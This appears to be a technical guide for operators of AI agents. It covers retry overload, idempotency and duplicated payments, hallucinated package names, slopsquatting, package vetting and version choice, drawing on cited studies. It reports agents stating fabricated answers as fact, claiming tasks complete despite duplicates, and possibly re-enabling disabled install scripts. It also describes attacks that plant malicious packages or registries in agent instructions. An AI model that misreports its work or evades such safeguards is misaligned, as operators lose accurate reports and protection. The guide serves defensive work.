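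### Why retries can keep a service down

Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second, and a brief fault cuts off 1,000 agents at once. If they all retry exactly ten seconds later, 1,000 requests arrive in one second. The service can answer 100 of them at best, and the other 900 agents wait ten seconds and retry together. The service could have handled all 1,000 requests if the agents had spread them evenly over the ten seconds.

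In practice the service may answer far fewer than 100. When the service is busy, requests wait in a queue, and a caller that gets no reply within its time limit abandons its request and sends a new one. The old request is often still in the queue, so the service uses capacity on replies that no caller is waiting for while new copies keep arriving. This can continue after the original fault is gone, until the callers slow down or the service owner blocks some of them.

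### Spacing out the retries

The standard remedies for overload come from long experience with ordinary programs. The arithmetic behind them is the same when an agent is the caller, but few experiments have tested these remedies on agents.

With *exponential backoff*, a caller doubles its wait after each failure. This reduces the load, but agents that failed together still return together, so each caller also varies its wait at random. This variation is called *jitter*. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HiveMind*, describe a program that schedules the requests of agents sharing an account. It calculates the wait before each retry as

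min(d_max, d_base · 2^k + U(0, d_base)).

Here k counts the retries from zero, d_base is the basic wait, d_max is the longest wait allowed, and U(0, d_base) is a random amount between zero and d_base. Another common method, *full jitter*, picks the entire wait at random between zero and the doubled value. The table compares the two methods for a basic wait of 1 second and a maximum of 30 seconds, and shows an example of one caller using full jitter.

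| Retry | HiveMind's wait (seconds) | Full jitter (seconds) | The caller's wait | Total waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 0–1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2–3 | 0–2 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 4–5 | 0–4 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 8–9 | 0–8 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 16–17 | 0–16 | 9.1 | 18.9 |
| 6 | 30 | 0–30 | 22.3 | 41.2 |

For the fifth retry, HiveMind's formula spreads the callers' waits over only one second, while full jitter spreads them over 16. For the sixth, every caller waits exactly 30 seconds, because the formula applies its 30-second maximum after adding the random part. This hardly matters in HiveMind, which sends all retries through one queue, but it could matter if someone copied the formula into a thousand separate agents.

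If the service sends a Retry-After header, the caller should wait at least that long. HiveMind replaces its own calculated wait time with the header's value. But a failing service may send the same value to every caller, and they will then all retry at the same time, so it's better to add a few random seconds.

A *retry budget* limits the total number of retries, for example to 10% of ordinary traffic, rather than the number of attempts per request. If an account normally sends 1,000 requests a minute and the service fails completely, the budget allows 100 retries a minute, whereas a limit of three attempts per request would allow 2,000. An account that sends few requests also needs a small fixed allowance, since 10% of five requests is less than one retry.

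A *circuit breaker* temporarily stops all calls to a failing service. HiveMind's version refuses new requests for ten seconds once it has counted at least 20 recent requests and half or more have failed. Then it lets one through as a test. If that succeeds, normal traffic resumes, and otherwise the pause starts again. The breaker should ignore errors that the caller caused, such as a malformed request, because otherwise one faulty agent could cut off all the others. It protects only the service it watches, so an agent whose framework responds to failure by switching tools may move its load to another service.

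### One limiter for the whole account

Twenty agents that each keep to 120 requests a minute can still send 2,400 together. Limiting each agent to 6 a minute would keep the total to 120, but it would waste capacity whenever some agents are idle. With a shared limiter, every agent sends its requests through one program, which keeps a single token bucket for the account and releases requests as tokens become available. The limiter has to cover every machine that uses the account. HiveMind, for example, currently runs on one machine, so it can't count requests that agents on other machines send directly.

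The evidence on contention between agents comes mostly from simulation. Agyemang and colleagues report one real incident, from April 2026, in which they started eleven Claude Code agents on a single key for Anthropic's models. Eight finished, and three failed partway through, wasting about 135,000 tokens. The researchers conclude that all eleven would have finished if they had started five seconds apart, since the eight that finished happened to have staggered their requests. This may be right, but none of the three failed because of a 429, the error for sending too many requests. Two lost their connections, and the third received a 502, which an intermediate server returns when it can't get a valid reply from the server behind it. All the traffic also went through one network proxy, so the bottleneck might have been the proxy and not Anthropic's service.

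A further test ran simulated agents against an imitation server. When five agents shared a limit of 50 requests a minute, all of them finished. When ten shared it, all of them failed, even though the server produced no random errors. HiveMind reduced this to one failure in ten. But the simulated agents quit at the first error they could not recover from, apparently including a rate-limit refusal. Client libraries for real services often retry refused requests, so the 100% failure rate is probably a poor estimate for real agents.

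A simulated replay of the April incident gives some idea of which HiveMind feature matters. With every feature on, all eleven agents finished. Seven failed with retries turned off, and nine failed when HiveMind only limited the number of requests in progress. In another test of the same scenario, two agents failed even with every feature on, so differences of one or two mean little.

When an agent overuses a shared service, the people most affected are often the operator's own colleagues. For example, an online shop might use a paid address service with a quota of 10,000 requests a day, reset at midnight. Customers at the checkout use 250 an hour. One night an agent tidies the customer database and makes 5,000 requests between midnight and 1 a.m. The quota then runs out at 8 p.m., and for four hours nobody can check a delivery address. The engineer on duty is unlikely to suspect the agent,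 because it finished its work 19 hours earlier.

This kind of harm seems to be poorly documented, possibly because it looks like any other outage. Separate keys don't prevent it if the service applies the quota to the whole account, but giving the agent its own account, as for spending, does. If the service's terms don't allow a second account, the shared limiter can reserve the checkout's 6,000 requests and leave the agents at most 4,000, or somewhat fewer to allow for busy days. Priorities help with rate limits too. HiveMind lets the operator mark tasks as critical, high, normal or low and serves urgent ones first, though even critical requests fail once the day's quota is used up.

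### How agents respond to refusals and timeouts

Few experiments isolate the effect of rate limits on agents. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) gave agents simulated booking, support and shopping tasks and injected one type of fault at a time. Agents completed 93.75% of the runs with rate-limit errors and 98.75% of those with timeouts, a difference of only four runs out of 80. The study used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Gupta reports that agents tended to abandon a task after a rate-limit error instead of retrying. This leaves the operator's task unfinished but avoids adding load to the service.

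Kaynar and colleagues included timeouts that had a 50% chance of clearing at each retry. Agents gave the correct answer in 60% of these runs, reported a failure or gave no result in 25%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 15%. Truncated data caused the most fabrication, at 38%, presumably because it didn't look like an error. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents with twelve types of fault and found a similar pattern. The best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77, and the failures were usually silent.

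An operator therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's final report to learn that a service was refusing its requests. The harness should count the refusals, timeouts and retries for each service and raise an alert when they are unusually common. These experiments mainly grade the agent's result, so they give little idea of how much extra load agents put on an already struggling service.

### Writes and the duplicated payment

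The advice on retries applies only to requests that can safely be sent twice, such as reading a page, and not to paying a bill. Suppose an agent pays a print shop's invoice for $480 and gets no reply within 30 seconds. The request may have been lost, the payment may have gone through without the reply arriving, or the request may still be waiting and go through a minute later. The agent can't tell which happened, so paying again could send the shop $960, while not paying again could leave it unpaid.

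An *idempotent* request has the same effect whether the caller sends it once or several times. "Mark invoice 2291 as paid" is idempotent, but "pay $480" isn't. To make the payment safe to repeat, the caller attaches a unique string called an *idempotency key*, such as "invoice-2291-payment", to the first request and every retry. The service stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns that result without making another payment. Stripe, a payment company, returns an error if a repeated key comes with a different amount.

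Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services for billing, email, social posts, support tickets, data and software releases. A hidden ledger recorded every action that took effect. In runs where the service clearly refused a request, such as with a 429, agents duplicated an action only 0.4% of the time.

When a request timed out because the reply was lost after the action had gone through, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. But when the original request was still on its way, the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent it again before the original arrived.

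An agent can't tell a late request from a lost one by checking more carefully, because every check gives the same answer until the late request takes effect. An agent that would eventually resend a lost request will therefore also resend one that is later than expected. Waiting before checking works if the longest possible delay is short and known. When the delay was always 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds led to exactly one action in 99% of runs, but waiting an hour did so in only 84% when the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours.

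Keys were much more effective. When Li changed the simulated services so that every write accepted one, duplicates from late requests fell from 61% to 9% across the four models tested. Almost all the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key. In two cases an agent made up a new key for the retry, so the service couldn't recognize it as a repeat. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate.

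When a software layer below the model automatically retried failed calls up to three times without telling the agent, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Agyemang and colleagues found automatic retries to be HiveMind's most useful feature, but HiveMind retries calls to a language model. A duplicate there wastes some tokens, whereas a duplicate payment costs the operator $480. A library that treats both kinds of call alike is unsafe for writes, so operators should check its default settings.

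It is better for the harness, not the model, to create the idempotency keys. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, calculate each key from the agent's identity, the action's type and content, and the time period in which it happens. If the harness recalculates the key for each attempt, a retry just after the period ends gets a new key, as does an email that the model has slightly reworded. Two genuine payments of the same amount within one period could also share a key, and the service would then drop the second. A key based on the invoice number avoids these problems, provided the invoice calls for only one payment. The harness should save the key before sending the first request, so that the key survives a crash.

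Many services don't accept idempotency keys. For those, the operator should switch off automatic retries of writes and have the agent check whether the action has taken effect. Mansoor and colleagues let this check return yes, no or unknown. They also warn that finding a record doesn't prove the write succeeded, since a failed write can leave a half-complete record. If the answer is still unknown, the agent should ask a person, especially before repeating a payment or an email, which may be impossible to reverse.

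Li found that when agents couldn't check whether an action had gone through, they often asked the simulated operator. They duplicated 13% of the actions they couldn't check, compared with about 30% of those they could, where they trusted a check made too early. However, the simulated operator always knew the true answer, and a real one might have to call the bank to find out.

The wording of the task also affects how often agents duplicate actions. Li's tasks ended with a request that every action happen exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% in the cases where a check could have prevented them. Operators can easily add the sentence, but they still need to compare the service's own records with what the agent was supposed to do, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

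## Checking that a package exists and can be trusted

Installing a package from a public registry is usually free and takes only a few requests, so spending caps and rate limits don't control which code an agent brings into a project. That code normally runs with the agent's permissions and can read any keys the agent can. Someone therefore has to check the package, starting with whether it exists, because language models sometimes make up package names.

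### Why models invent package names

A model writes a package name as it writes any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. It can't look the name up unless the harness provides a tool for searching the registry. Many package names are easy to guess because they follow conventions, but a guess can also produce a plausible name that nobody has used. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes one such name, react-codeshift, which appears to blend jscodeshift and react-codemod, two real tools for rewriting JavaScript code.

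In Python, the name used to import a package often differs from the name used to install it. A program that contains `import sklearn` needs the package scikit-learn, so a model that has read many such programs may try to install "sklearn". People make the same mistake. PyPI has a placeholder called sklearn that tells users to install scikit-learn instead, and *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports that the placeholder was downloaded about 1.77 million times in 30 days.

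An attacker can ask a model thousands of programming questions, note which packages in the answers don't exist, and register one of those names with malicious code. This is called *slopsquatting*. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) attributes the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. The word combines "slop", meaning careless AI output, with "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspelled names of popular packages.

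Slopsquatting harms someone only if four things happen: an attacker registers a package name that a model invented, a model later repeats that name to someone else, the agent or its user installs the package, and the malicious code runs. The code often runs during installation, because a Python package can include a setup program and an npm package can include a "postinstall" script. Otherwise it runs when a program first imports the package. The operator can do little about the first two steps, but can control what the agent installs and what the installed code can reach.

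### How often models do it

The standard measurement comes from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025). The researchers gave Python and JavaScript questions to 16 models, three of them commercial GPT models, and collected 576,000 code samples. Few samples included an install command, so the researchers also asked each model to list the packages needed. They then checked the names against the full package lists of PyPI and npm. On average, 5.2% of the names from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models matched no package. The models invented 205,474 different names.

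The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. An attacker can therefore find names that a model will repeat. However, the test reused identical prompts, and a victim would probably word the question differently. The attacker also has to guess which model the victim uses, since 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model.

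Those models are now old. In April 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same sets of questions to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented. DeepSeek, the only open model, had a rate of 4.8%, within the range of the commercial models. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registers one of these could reach customers of several companies. Earlier versions of the paper reported 127 shared names and rates of up to 6.1%, partly because they counted correct import statements as invented packages.

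The old commercial rate therefore seems to hold roughly, but the studies are only loosely comparable. Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking models for lists. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the new rates too low.

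The old rate for open models still looks realistic for small ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models. Nearly half the names from one of the smallest models, which have fewer than two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), were invented. Adding information about relevant real packages to the prompt cut the average to 11.5%. An operator who runs a small model locally to save money can expect many more invented names than from a commercial service.

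None of these rates applies directly to an agent that can search a registry, because it can look a name up first or correct it after an installation fails. In one control test, Bagmar and Saraf gave agents a project that used Celery, a common Python library, without naming the package in the project's instructions. All seven models found the right name in every run. But Celery is an easy case, and TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* shows a coding agent inventing a package name. No large study seems to have measured how often agents with registry access still invent package names.

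Agents also seldom add new dependencies to projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 changes that agents had proposed to public projects and found that only 345 of them, or 1.3%, added a new dependency. Those 345 changes added 2,128 dependencies in total, many while setting up entire new projects. The study counts only additions to manifests, so it misses packages that an agent installs temporarily while working.

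### Attacks and confirmed harm

Churilov also found that, after about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that the five models had invented. If 5% of package mentions are inventions and people have registered 1% of the invented names, about one mention in 2,000 leads to a package registered under an invented name. This assumes that people are no more likely to register names that models invent often than names they invent rarely, but an attacker would prefer the frequent ones. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. One was an empty reservation and another had no code, but Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22.

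The models also suggested at least 23 package names that attackers had used for malware before the registries removed it. The attackers may have chosen these names for reasons unrelated to AI, such as their similarity to a popular package. The same uncertainty applies to PhantomRaven, an npm malware campaign that Koi Security described in October 2025. Koi linked the campaign's package names to slopsquatting, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*. But a name that looks like a model's invention doesn't show how any particular victim came to install the package.

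Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* (2026) describes another malicious package, unused-imports, which models suggest instead of eslint-plugin-unused-imports. In early 2026 it still had about 233 downloads a week. By then npm had put it under a security hold, which replaces a package with a harmless placeholder, so those downloads show that people or programs still request the name, not that they received malware. All these cases involve real malicious packages, but none has an identified victim who installed one because a model had invented its name.

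The best-known examples are demonstrations by researchers. Bar Lanyado registered an empty package called huggingface-cli, a name that models kept inventing, and Root.cz reports more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Eriksen registered the name react-codeshift in January 2026, when 237 code repositories already mentioned it. Nearly all were copies of one set of "skills" (instruction files for agents) written by a language model. After the first day, the empty package was downloaded one to four times a day. Eriksen attributes these downloads to agents because unused packages normally drop to zero, but download counts don't identify who is downloading. In July 2026, *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) described researchers using invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

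### Real packages that are still wrong

A package name invented by a model is fairly harmless until someone registers it, because the installation fails. Once registered, it becomes dangerous and passes any test of whether the package exists, which is why Spracklen and colleagues reject filtering against a registry's list. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors a model as it writes a package name and aims to eliminate invented names, but even a perfect version couldn't tell whether an existing package is safe or malicious.

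A package can also be real but unrelated to the task. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, checked four package names that a paper had listed as invented and found all four on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package for that is tabula-py, whereas tabula formats text tables and was last released in 2012. An agent that installs tabula may waste an hour trying to make it read a PDF, and may leave it in the manifest after finding tabula-py.

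Malicious packages are common too. The security company Sonatype found 454,648 new ones in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. The threat from installing packages is smaller than this total suggests, because 56% were "repository abuse" such as spam, and another 28% were potentially unwanted programs, including empty packages. The remaining 16% is still about 73,000 packages.

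A package the project doesn't need adds risk even if its own code is harmless. Bagmar and Saraf cite a 2019 finding that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. An attacker who takes over any of those maintainers' accounts may be able to reach the project. The newspaper's agent added ten packages to draw a cloud, when one image file would have been enough.

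### What agents notice

Bagmar and Saraf tested whether agents notice a bad package when a project's own instructions tell them to install it. They asked nine combinations of seven models and four harnesses to set up small Python projects with such instructions. The agents almost always caught an obvious misspelling such as "tranformers". They did worse with plausible variants such as azurecore, where the real package is azure-core. Cursor's agent installed these in 28 of 30 runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 caught all of them in both harnesses that ran it.

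Most agents failed to notice an untrustworthy package source. In one test, the instructions told the installer to fetch packages from an extra registry, which served a package that collected the names of environment variables, where programs often keep their keys. In the Claude Code harness, Opus 4.8 refused to install the package in all ten runs. It downloaded and unpacked the package and read the code without installing it. In another harness, Copilot CLI, the same model caught the problem in only 9 of 30 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern in a version of the test with an outside web address, catching the problem in every Copilot CLI run and no Claude Code run. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that did well in one harness will be careful in another.

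Asking for a review after installation is unreliable protection. In one test, Sonnet installed the malicious package in all ten runs, then identified it in all ten when the user asked for a quick security review, but by then the code had already run. A warning in advance works better if it names the right danger. OpenAI's Codex agents detected a hidden extra registry in 0% of runs without a warning and 93% with the most specific warning.

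Agents may also trust a file because it looks like documentation. In August 2026, researchers registered a package name that companies' documentation for AI agents already mentioned. *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (The News International, 2026) reports that a Fortune 500 company's coding agent, whose model had not invented the name, contacted the researchers' server within an hour.

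### The checks, in order

The agent should first consider whether the project needs a new package at all. The language's standard library or an existing dependency may already do the job, or the agent may be able to write a short function instead. It shouldn't write its own encryption or other code in which small mistakes are dangerous. If a package still seems necessary, the agent should report how many transitive dependencies come with it.

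The agent should then look up the exact name in the registry without installing anything. On npm, `npm view <name>` does this. A "404 Not Found" response means that the package doesn't exist, but a timeout or a rate-limit refusal doesn't show whether it exists, and Churilov recorded such cases as unknown. If the package doesn't exist, the agent should remove its name from the code and instructions, since someone may register it later. It shouldn't keep trying similar names until one installs.

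The next check is whether the package belongs to the intended project. The safest way to find out is to follow the link to the registry from the project's official website or code repository. A link from the package page to the repository is weaker evidence, because an impostor's page can link to the real project's repository. Official documentation can also be wrong. In July 2025, the instructions for MikroORM, a database tool, included a command to run a package that didn't exist, which Eriksen discovered when he tried it (*npx Confusion*). The package's description should also match the task, a check that would have ruled out tabula.

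The publisher's account should belong to the project's known maintainers. Some registries also support trusted publishing, which ties releases to a particular code repository so that maintainers don't need a long-lived password. These checks are useful evidence that a package can be trusted, but not proof. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a weakness in npm's version, and attackers can also take over a real maintainer's account.

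Checking a package's age helps to expose invented names that someone has recently registered. In Churilov's largest group, the later registrations came a median of 89 days after the start of the observation period. Requiring a person to approve any package less than six months old would catch many new malicious packages, along with some good new projects. An attacker can defeat this rule by waiting, and tabula would pass it easily. The rule depends on when the package first appeared, whereas a cooldown applies to each new release and is part of choosing a version.

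The last check is whether the package runs code during installation. For npm, `npm view` can show the package's scripts. For Python, someone can download the archive from PyPI's website and unpack it in an isolated environment. Using `pip download` is less safe because it may run a source package's setup code to find its dependencies. Some packages have a legitimate install script that compiles parts of the package, but a script that reads keys or contacts an unrelated server is a reason not to install the package.

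A hook can perform most of these checks before each installation. Bagmar and Saraf wrote one of about 400 lines that looks for misspellings, missing or new packages, untrusted sources and known security flaws. It caught ten of the eleven scenarios they tested it on, but they had built it for those same scenarios. The one it missed involved a real but unrelated package, which a program can't recognise as wrong without knowing what the project needs. The hook's name and source checks flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages, so false alarms should be manageable. It inspects only `pip install` commands, so an agent that uses another installer, such as `uv sync`, would bypass it.

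*Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes an earlier check, on the code a model writes. It matches import names to package names and examines each package's registry information. If a package looks invented, the system prompts the model again at a higher "temperature", a setting that makes its word choices more random. This may break the repetition that Spracklen and colleagues found. But they also found that models invent more names at high temperatures, so every new answer needs the same check.

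### Limiting what an agent can install

An *allowlist* names the packages that an agent may install without asking. It should cover transitive dependencies, or an approved package can bring in unapproved ones. This makes the list long, and if the operator is slow to add packages, colleagues will work around it. A later release of an approved package can also be unsafe. In 2026, attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular library for calling language models. Bagmar and Saraf report more than 119,000 downloads in under three hours.

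An *internal registry proxy* is a server that fetches packages from public registries on behalf of everyone in an organisation. It can enforce the allowlist for every installation program, including those that a hook doesn't recognise. It also keeps copies, which reduces repeated downloads from the public registry. The proxy works only if the network blocks direct access to outside registries, since otherwise one line in a project's instructions can send the agent to one of them. A proxy that fetches anything on request passes malicious packages along, and it may keep serving its copy after the public registry has removed the original.

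The proxy also needs to look up the organisation's private package names only in the internal registry, to prevent an attack called dependency confusion. If it searches the public registry too, an attacker can publish a package there with the same name and a higher version number, which some installers will select.

An *isolated install* takes place in a container or virtual machine that holds no valuable keys and can contact only the proxy. A Python "virtual environment" doesn't provide this isolation, because it separates one project's packages from another's but still lets their code read the user's files and keys. Isolation protects only the machine where the agent works. If the package goes into the finished product, its code will later run on the company's servers with real customer data, and malicious code may do nothing until then.

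Disabling install scripts removes one opportunity for an attack. The npm option is `--ignore-scripts`, and in Python `--only-binary :all:` makes pip refuse packages that it would have to build from source. Some legitimate packages then won't install or work, and an agent may respond by turning scripts back on, so the setting should be somewhere the agent can't change it. Even with scripts disabled, a package's code will still run when the program imports it. The option also doesn't make `npx`, the command in the react-codeshift instructions, safe, because `npx` downloads a package and runs it immediately.

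## Choosing a package version

An agent can pick a real, trustworthy package and still declare a bad version of it. The newspaper's agent, for example, added a three-year-old release of the icon package that had a publicly known flaw. Models are prone to this mistake because they learn version numbers from training text, and maintainers keep publishing releases after that text was collected.

### Four ways a version can be wrong

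A *nonexistent* version is a number that the maintainers never published. A *stale* version doesn't resolve to the package's latest stable release. A *known-vulnerable* version has a security flaw that was already public when the agent chose it. An *incompatible* version doesn't work with the project's code, its other packages or its version of the programming language. (A sound version can still contain single functions that its maintainers have deprecated.)

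Each fault needs its own check. The installer rejects a nonexistent version, so the agent finds out at once and loses little. Finding a stale version requires checking the registry, and finding a known-vulnerable one requires checking a database of published flaws. Both checks are needed because a stale version may have no known flaws and the latest version may have one that nobody has fixed yet. Incompatibility often appears only when someone builds the project and runs its tests.

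Many packages use *semantic versioning*, which numbers releases as major.minor.patch. A patch release, such as 2.3.1 after 2.3.0, should only fix bugs. A minor release, such as 2.4.0, adds features without breaking existing code. A major release, such as 3.0.0, may break existing code.

Suppose the icon package has four releases. Version 2.3.0 has the flaw and 2.3.4 fixes it. Version 2.9.1 came out two months ago. Version 3.1.0 came out yesterday and renames the function that draws the cloud. The table shows which version different lines in the manifest would install if the project has no lockfile.

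| Declared version | Installed today | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3.0 | 2.3.0 | Stale and known-vulnerable |
| 2.4.7 | Nothing | Nonexistent |
| At least 2.3.0, below 3.0.0 | 2.9.1 | Stale, but without the flaw |
| 3.1.0 | 3.1.0 | Incompatible with the website's code |
| At least 2.3.4 | 3.1.0 | Incompatible since yesterday |

An exact pin, such as 2.3.0, keeps a project on the same version, including any flaws in it, until someone changes the pin. A range picks up fixes automatically, but it can also pick up a malicious release. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep, in which a harmless script declared a dependency without a version. Reviewers could not have found anything wrong with the script, because the malicious release did not exist yet. Once an attacker published one, the next run of the script would install it. A common compromise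 is to combine a range with a lockfile, so that the version changes only when someone asks for an update.

Minor and patch version numbers are meant to indicate that a release won't break existing code, but some of these releases do. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) cites two studies of Java packages that found breaking changes in both kinds of release. Even a patch upgrade therefore needs testing.

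### How often agents choose a vulnerable version

*Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026; later retitled *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*) examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests, which are proposed edits that maintainers can accept or reject, to popular GitHub projects. Five coding agents, including Copilot, Devin and Claude Code, made 53,277 of the changes, and people made the rest. The researchers looked up each chosen version in a database of security flaws and counted only flaws that were public before the pull request.

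| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Versions added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions chosen | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Of these, a patched version existed | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Of these, the fix needs a major upgrade | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerable versions removed or replaced | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect (fixed minus introduced) | −98 | +1,316 |

The agent could usually have avoided the flaw by looking it up. The agents' mistakes were also harder to correct, since more than a third needed a major upgrade, which may mean rewriting code. Agents may be recalling old major versions that the maintainers no longer patch, but the study doesn't test that explanation.

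The net effect is probably the weakest evidence about how well agents choose versions, even though it looks like the most damaging result for them. The two groups differ by 1,414, and 1,149 of that comes from people fixing more flaws. If projects mostly ask people to clear security warnings, people will fix more flaws even if they choose versions no better than agents do. Singla and colleagues did not match the tasks between the two groups, and they treat the human figures only as context.

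Agents and people introduced almost the same number of critical flaws per 1,000 versions chosen, 7.7 and 7.6 respectively. Because agents introduced more flaws overall, critical flaws made up a smaller share of their total, 12.0% compared with 23.3% for people. The agents' excess was in the categories below critical. For example, they introduced 16.7 high-severity flaws per 1,000 versions, while people introduced 7.1. These counts do not show whether an attacker could exploit the flaws, because a project may never use the affected part of a package.

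These results may seem inconsistent with the study by Twist and Zhang, in which only 1.3% of agent pull requests added a dependency. The results differ partly because the studies count different things. A pull request that sets up a new project may add forty dependencies, which Twist and Zhang count as one pull request and Singla and colleagues count as forty changes. Singla and colleagues also count updates and removals.

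The different units don't fully explain the gap between the two studies. Both draw on the same collection of 33,596 agent pull requests, but Singla and colleagues' percentages imply about 24,000 additions by agents, whereas Twist and Zhang found 2,128. Twist and Zhang cover only four languages, but that is unlikely to account for an elevenfold gap. Much of the gap seems to be in npm, which supplies 71.8% of all the changes in Singla and colleagues' count. Twist and Zhang found just 95 new dependencies in 7,480 JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests. One of the two extraction programs may have missed many additions or counted things that weren't additions. Until someone compares the programs, the 1.3% figure is a doubtful estimate of how often agents add packages.

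Twist and Zhang also report that agents specified a version for 75.0% of the dependencies they added. The share ranged from 46.9% in C# to 100% in TypeScript and Go (Go's manifest format requires a version). They call specifying a version good practice, and it does make builds more predictable. But an agent can specify a stale or vulnerable version, so this result is compatible with the other study's findings.

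### Why vendors report much higher rates

Companies that sell security tools give far more alarming figures. *State of Dependency Management 2025* (Plate and Compagna, 2025), a report from the security company Endor Labs, found that 49% of the versions coding agents imported had known vulnerabilities and another 34% didn't exist. Only about one in five was safe. The vulnerable share ranged from 44% to 49% depending on the model, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks*.

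The highest of these rates is twenty times the rate Singla and colleagues found, but the two studies cover different stages of the work. Plate and Compagna tested what models recommend, while Singla and colleagues counted what agents had put into pull requests to established projects. By that later stage, an agent has usually been able to read the existing manifest, try the installation and correct a version that doesn't exist. Plate and Compagna also report a threefold improvement in safety when agents had suitable tools.

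Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded* tests a model's memory of package versions. Sonatype gave GPT-5 the names and current versions of 36,870 components from business software and asked which version to upgrade to, without access to a registry. GPT-5 named a nonexistent version in 27.76% of its answers. An installer would have rejected all of these, so the figure is best read as the share of wasted attempts. Only 23 of the 1,359 answers for which the model stated high confidence named a nonexistent version, compared with nearly half of its low-confidence answers.

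A follow-up, Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, gave the same task to seven models. About one in 16 versions recommended by the best newer models did not exist, but these models also advised keeping the current version about a third of the time, up from 17% for earlier models. In about 93–95% of these cases, the current version had no known flaw. In the rest, the most cautious models left 800 to 900 critical and high-severity flaws in place.

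When a model recommends an upgrade from memory, the new version can have more serious flaws than the old one. Three models recommended moving vLLM, a program for running language models, from version 0.4.0 to 0.6.3, which would have raised the number of critical and high-severity flaws from 5 to 16. Sonatype chose 0.17.0 instead.

Sonatype also tested a small, cheap model on 397 especially difficult components. The share of versions it made up fell from 88.9% to 6.8% when it could look them up in Sonatype's database. Sonatype sells access to that database and chose the components partly because this model had failed on them before, so the size of the improvement is probably exaggerated. Some improvement is plausible, because a model's training data doesn't include versions released after the data was collected.

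### How often agents look the version up

Most coding agents can query a registry, but they don't always do so. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave agents 60 programming tasks in six ecosystems (languages or platforms with their own packages). Each task asked for a feature without mentioning a dependency. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attempted every task three times. The table omits runs in which the agent didn't declare the expected package.

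| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Claude Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All six | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |
| Without GitHub Actions | 12 of 116 (10%) | 24 of 109 (22%) |

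The headline rates depend heavily on GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs such as tests whenever a project's code changes. The service has no command for adding a component, so the agents typed versions from memory. For example, they wrote `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was v7.0.1. These runs counted as stale, but they did not necessarily use old code, because maintainers normally move the "v4" label to each new 4.x release.

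The remaining difference between the models is almost entirely in Maven. Opus checked Maven's central registry before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek did so in 14. Excluding Maven and GitHub Actions, Opus chose a stale version in 7% of runs and DeepSeek in 6%.

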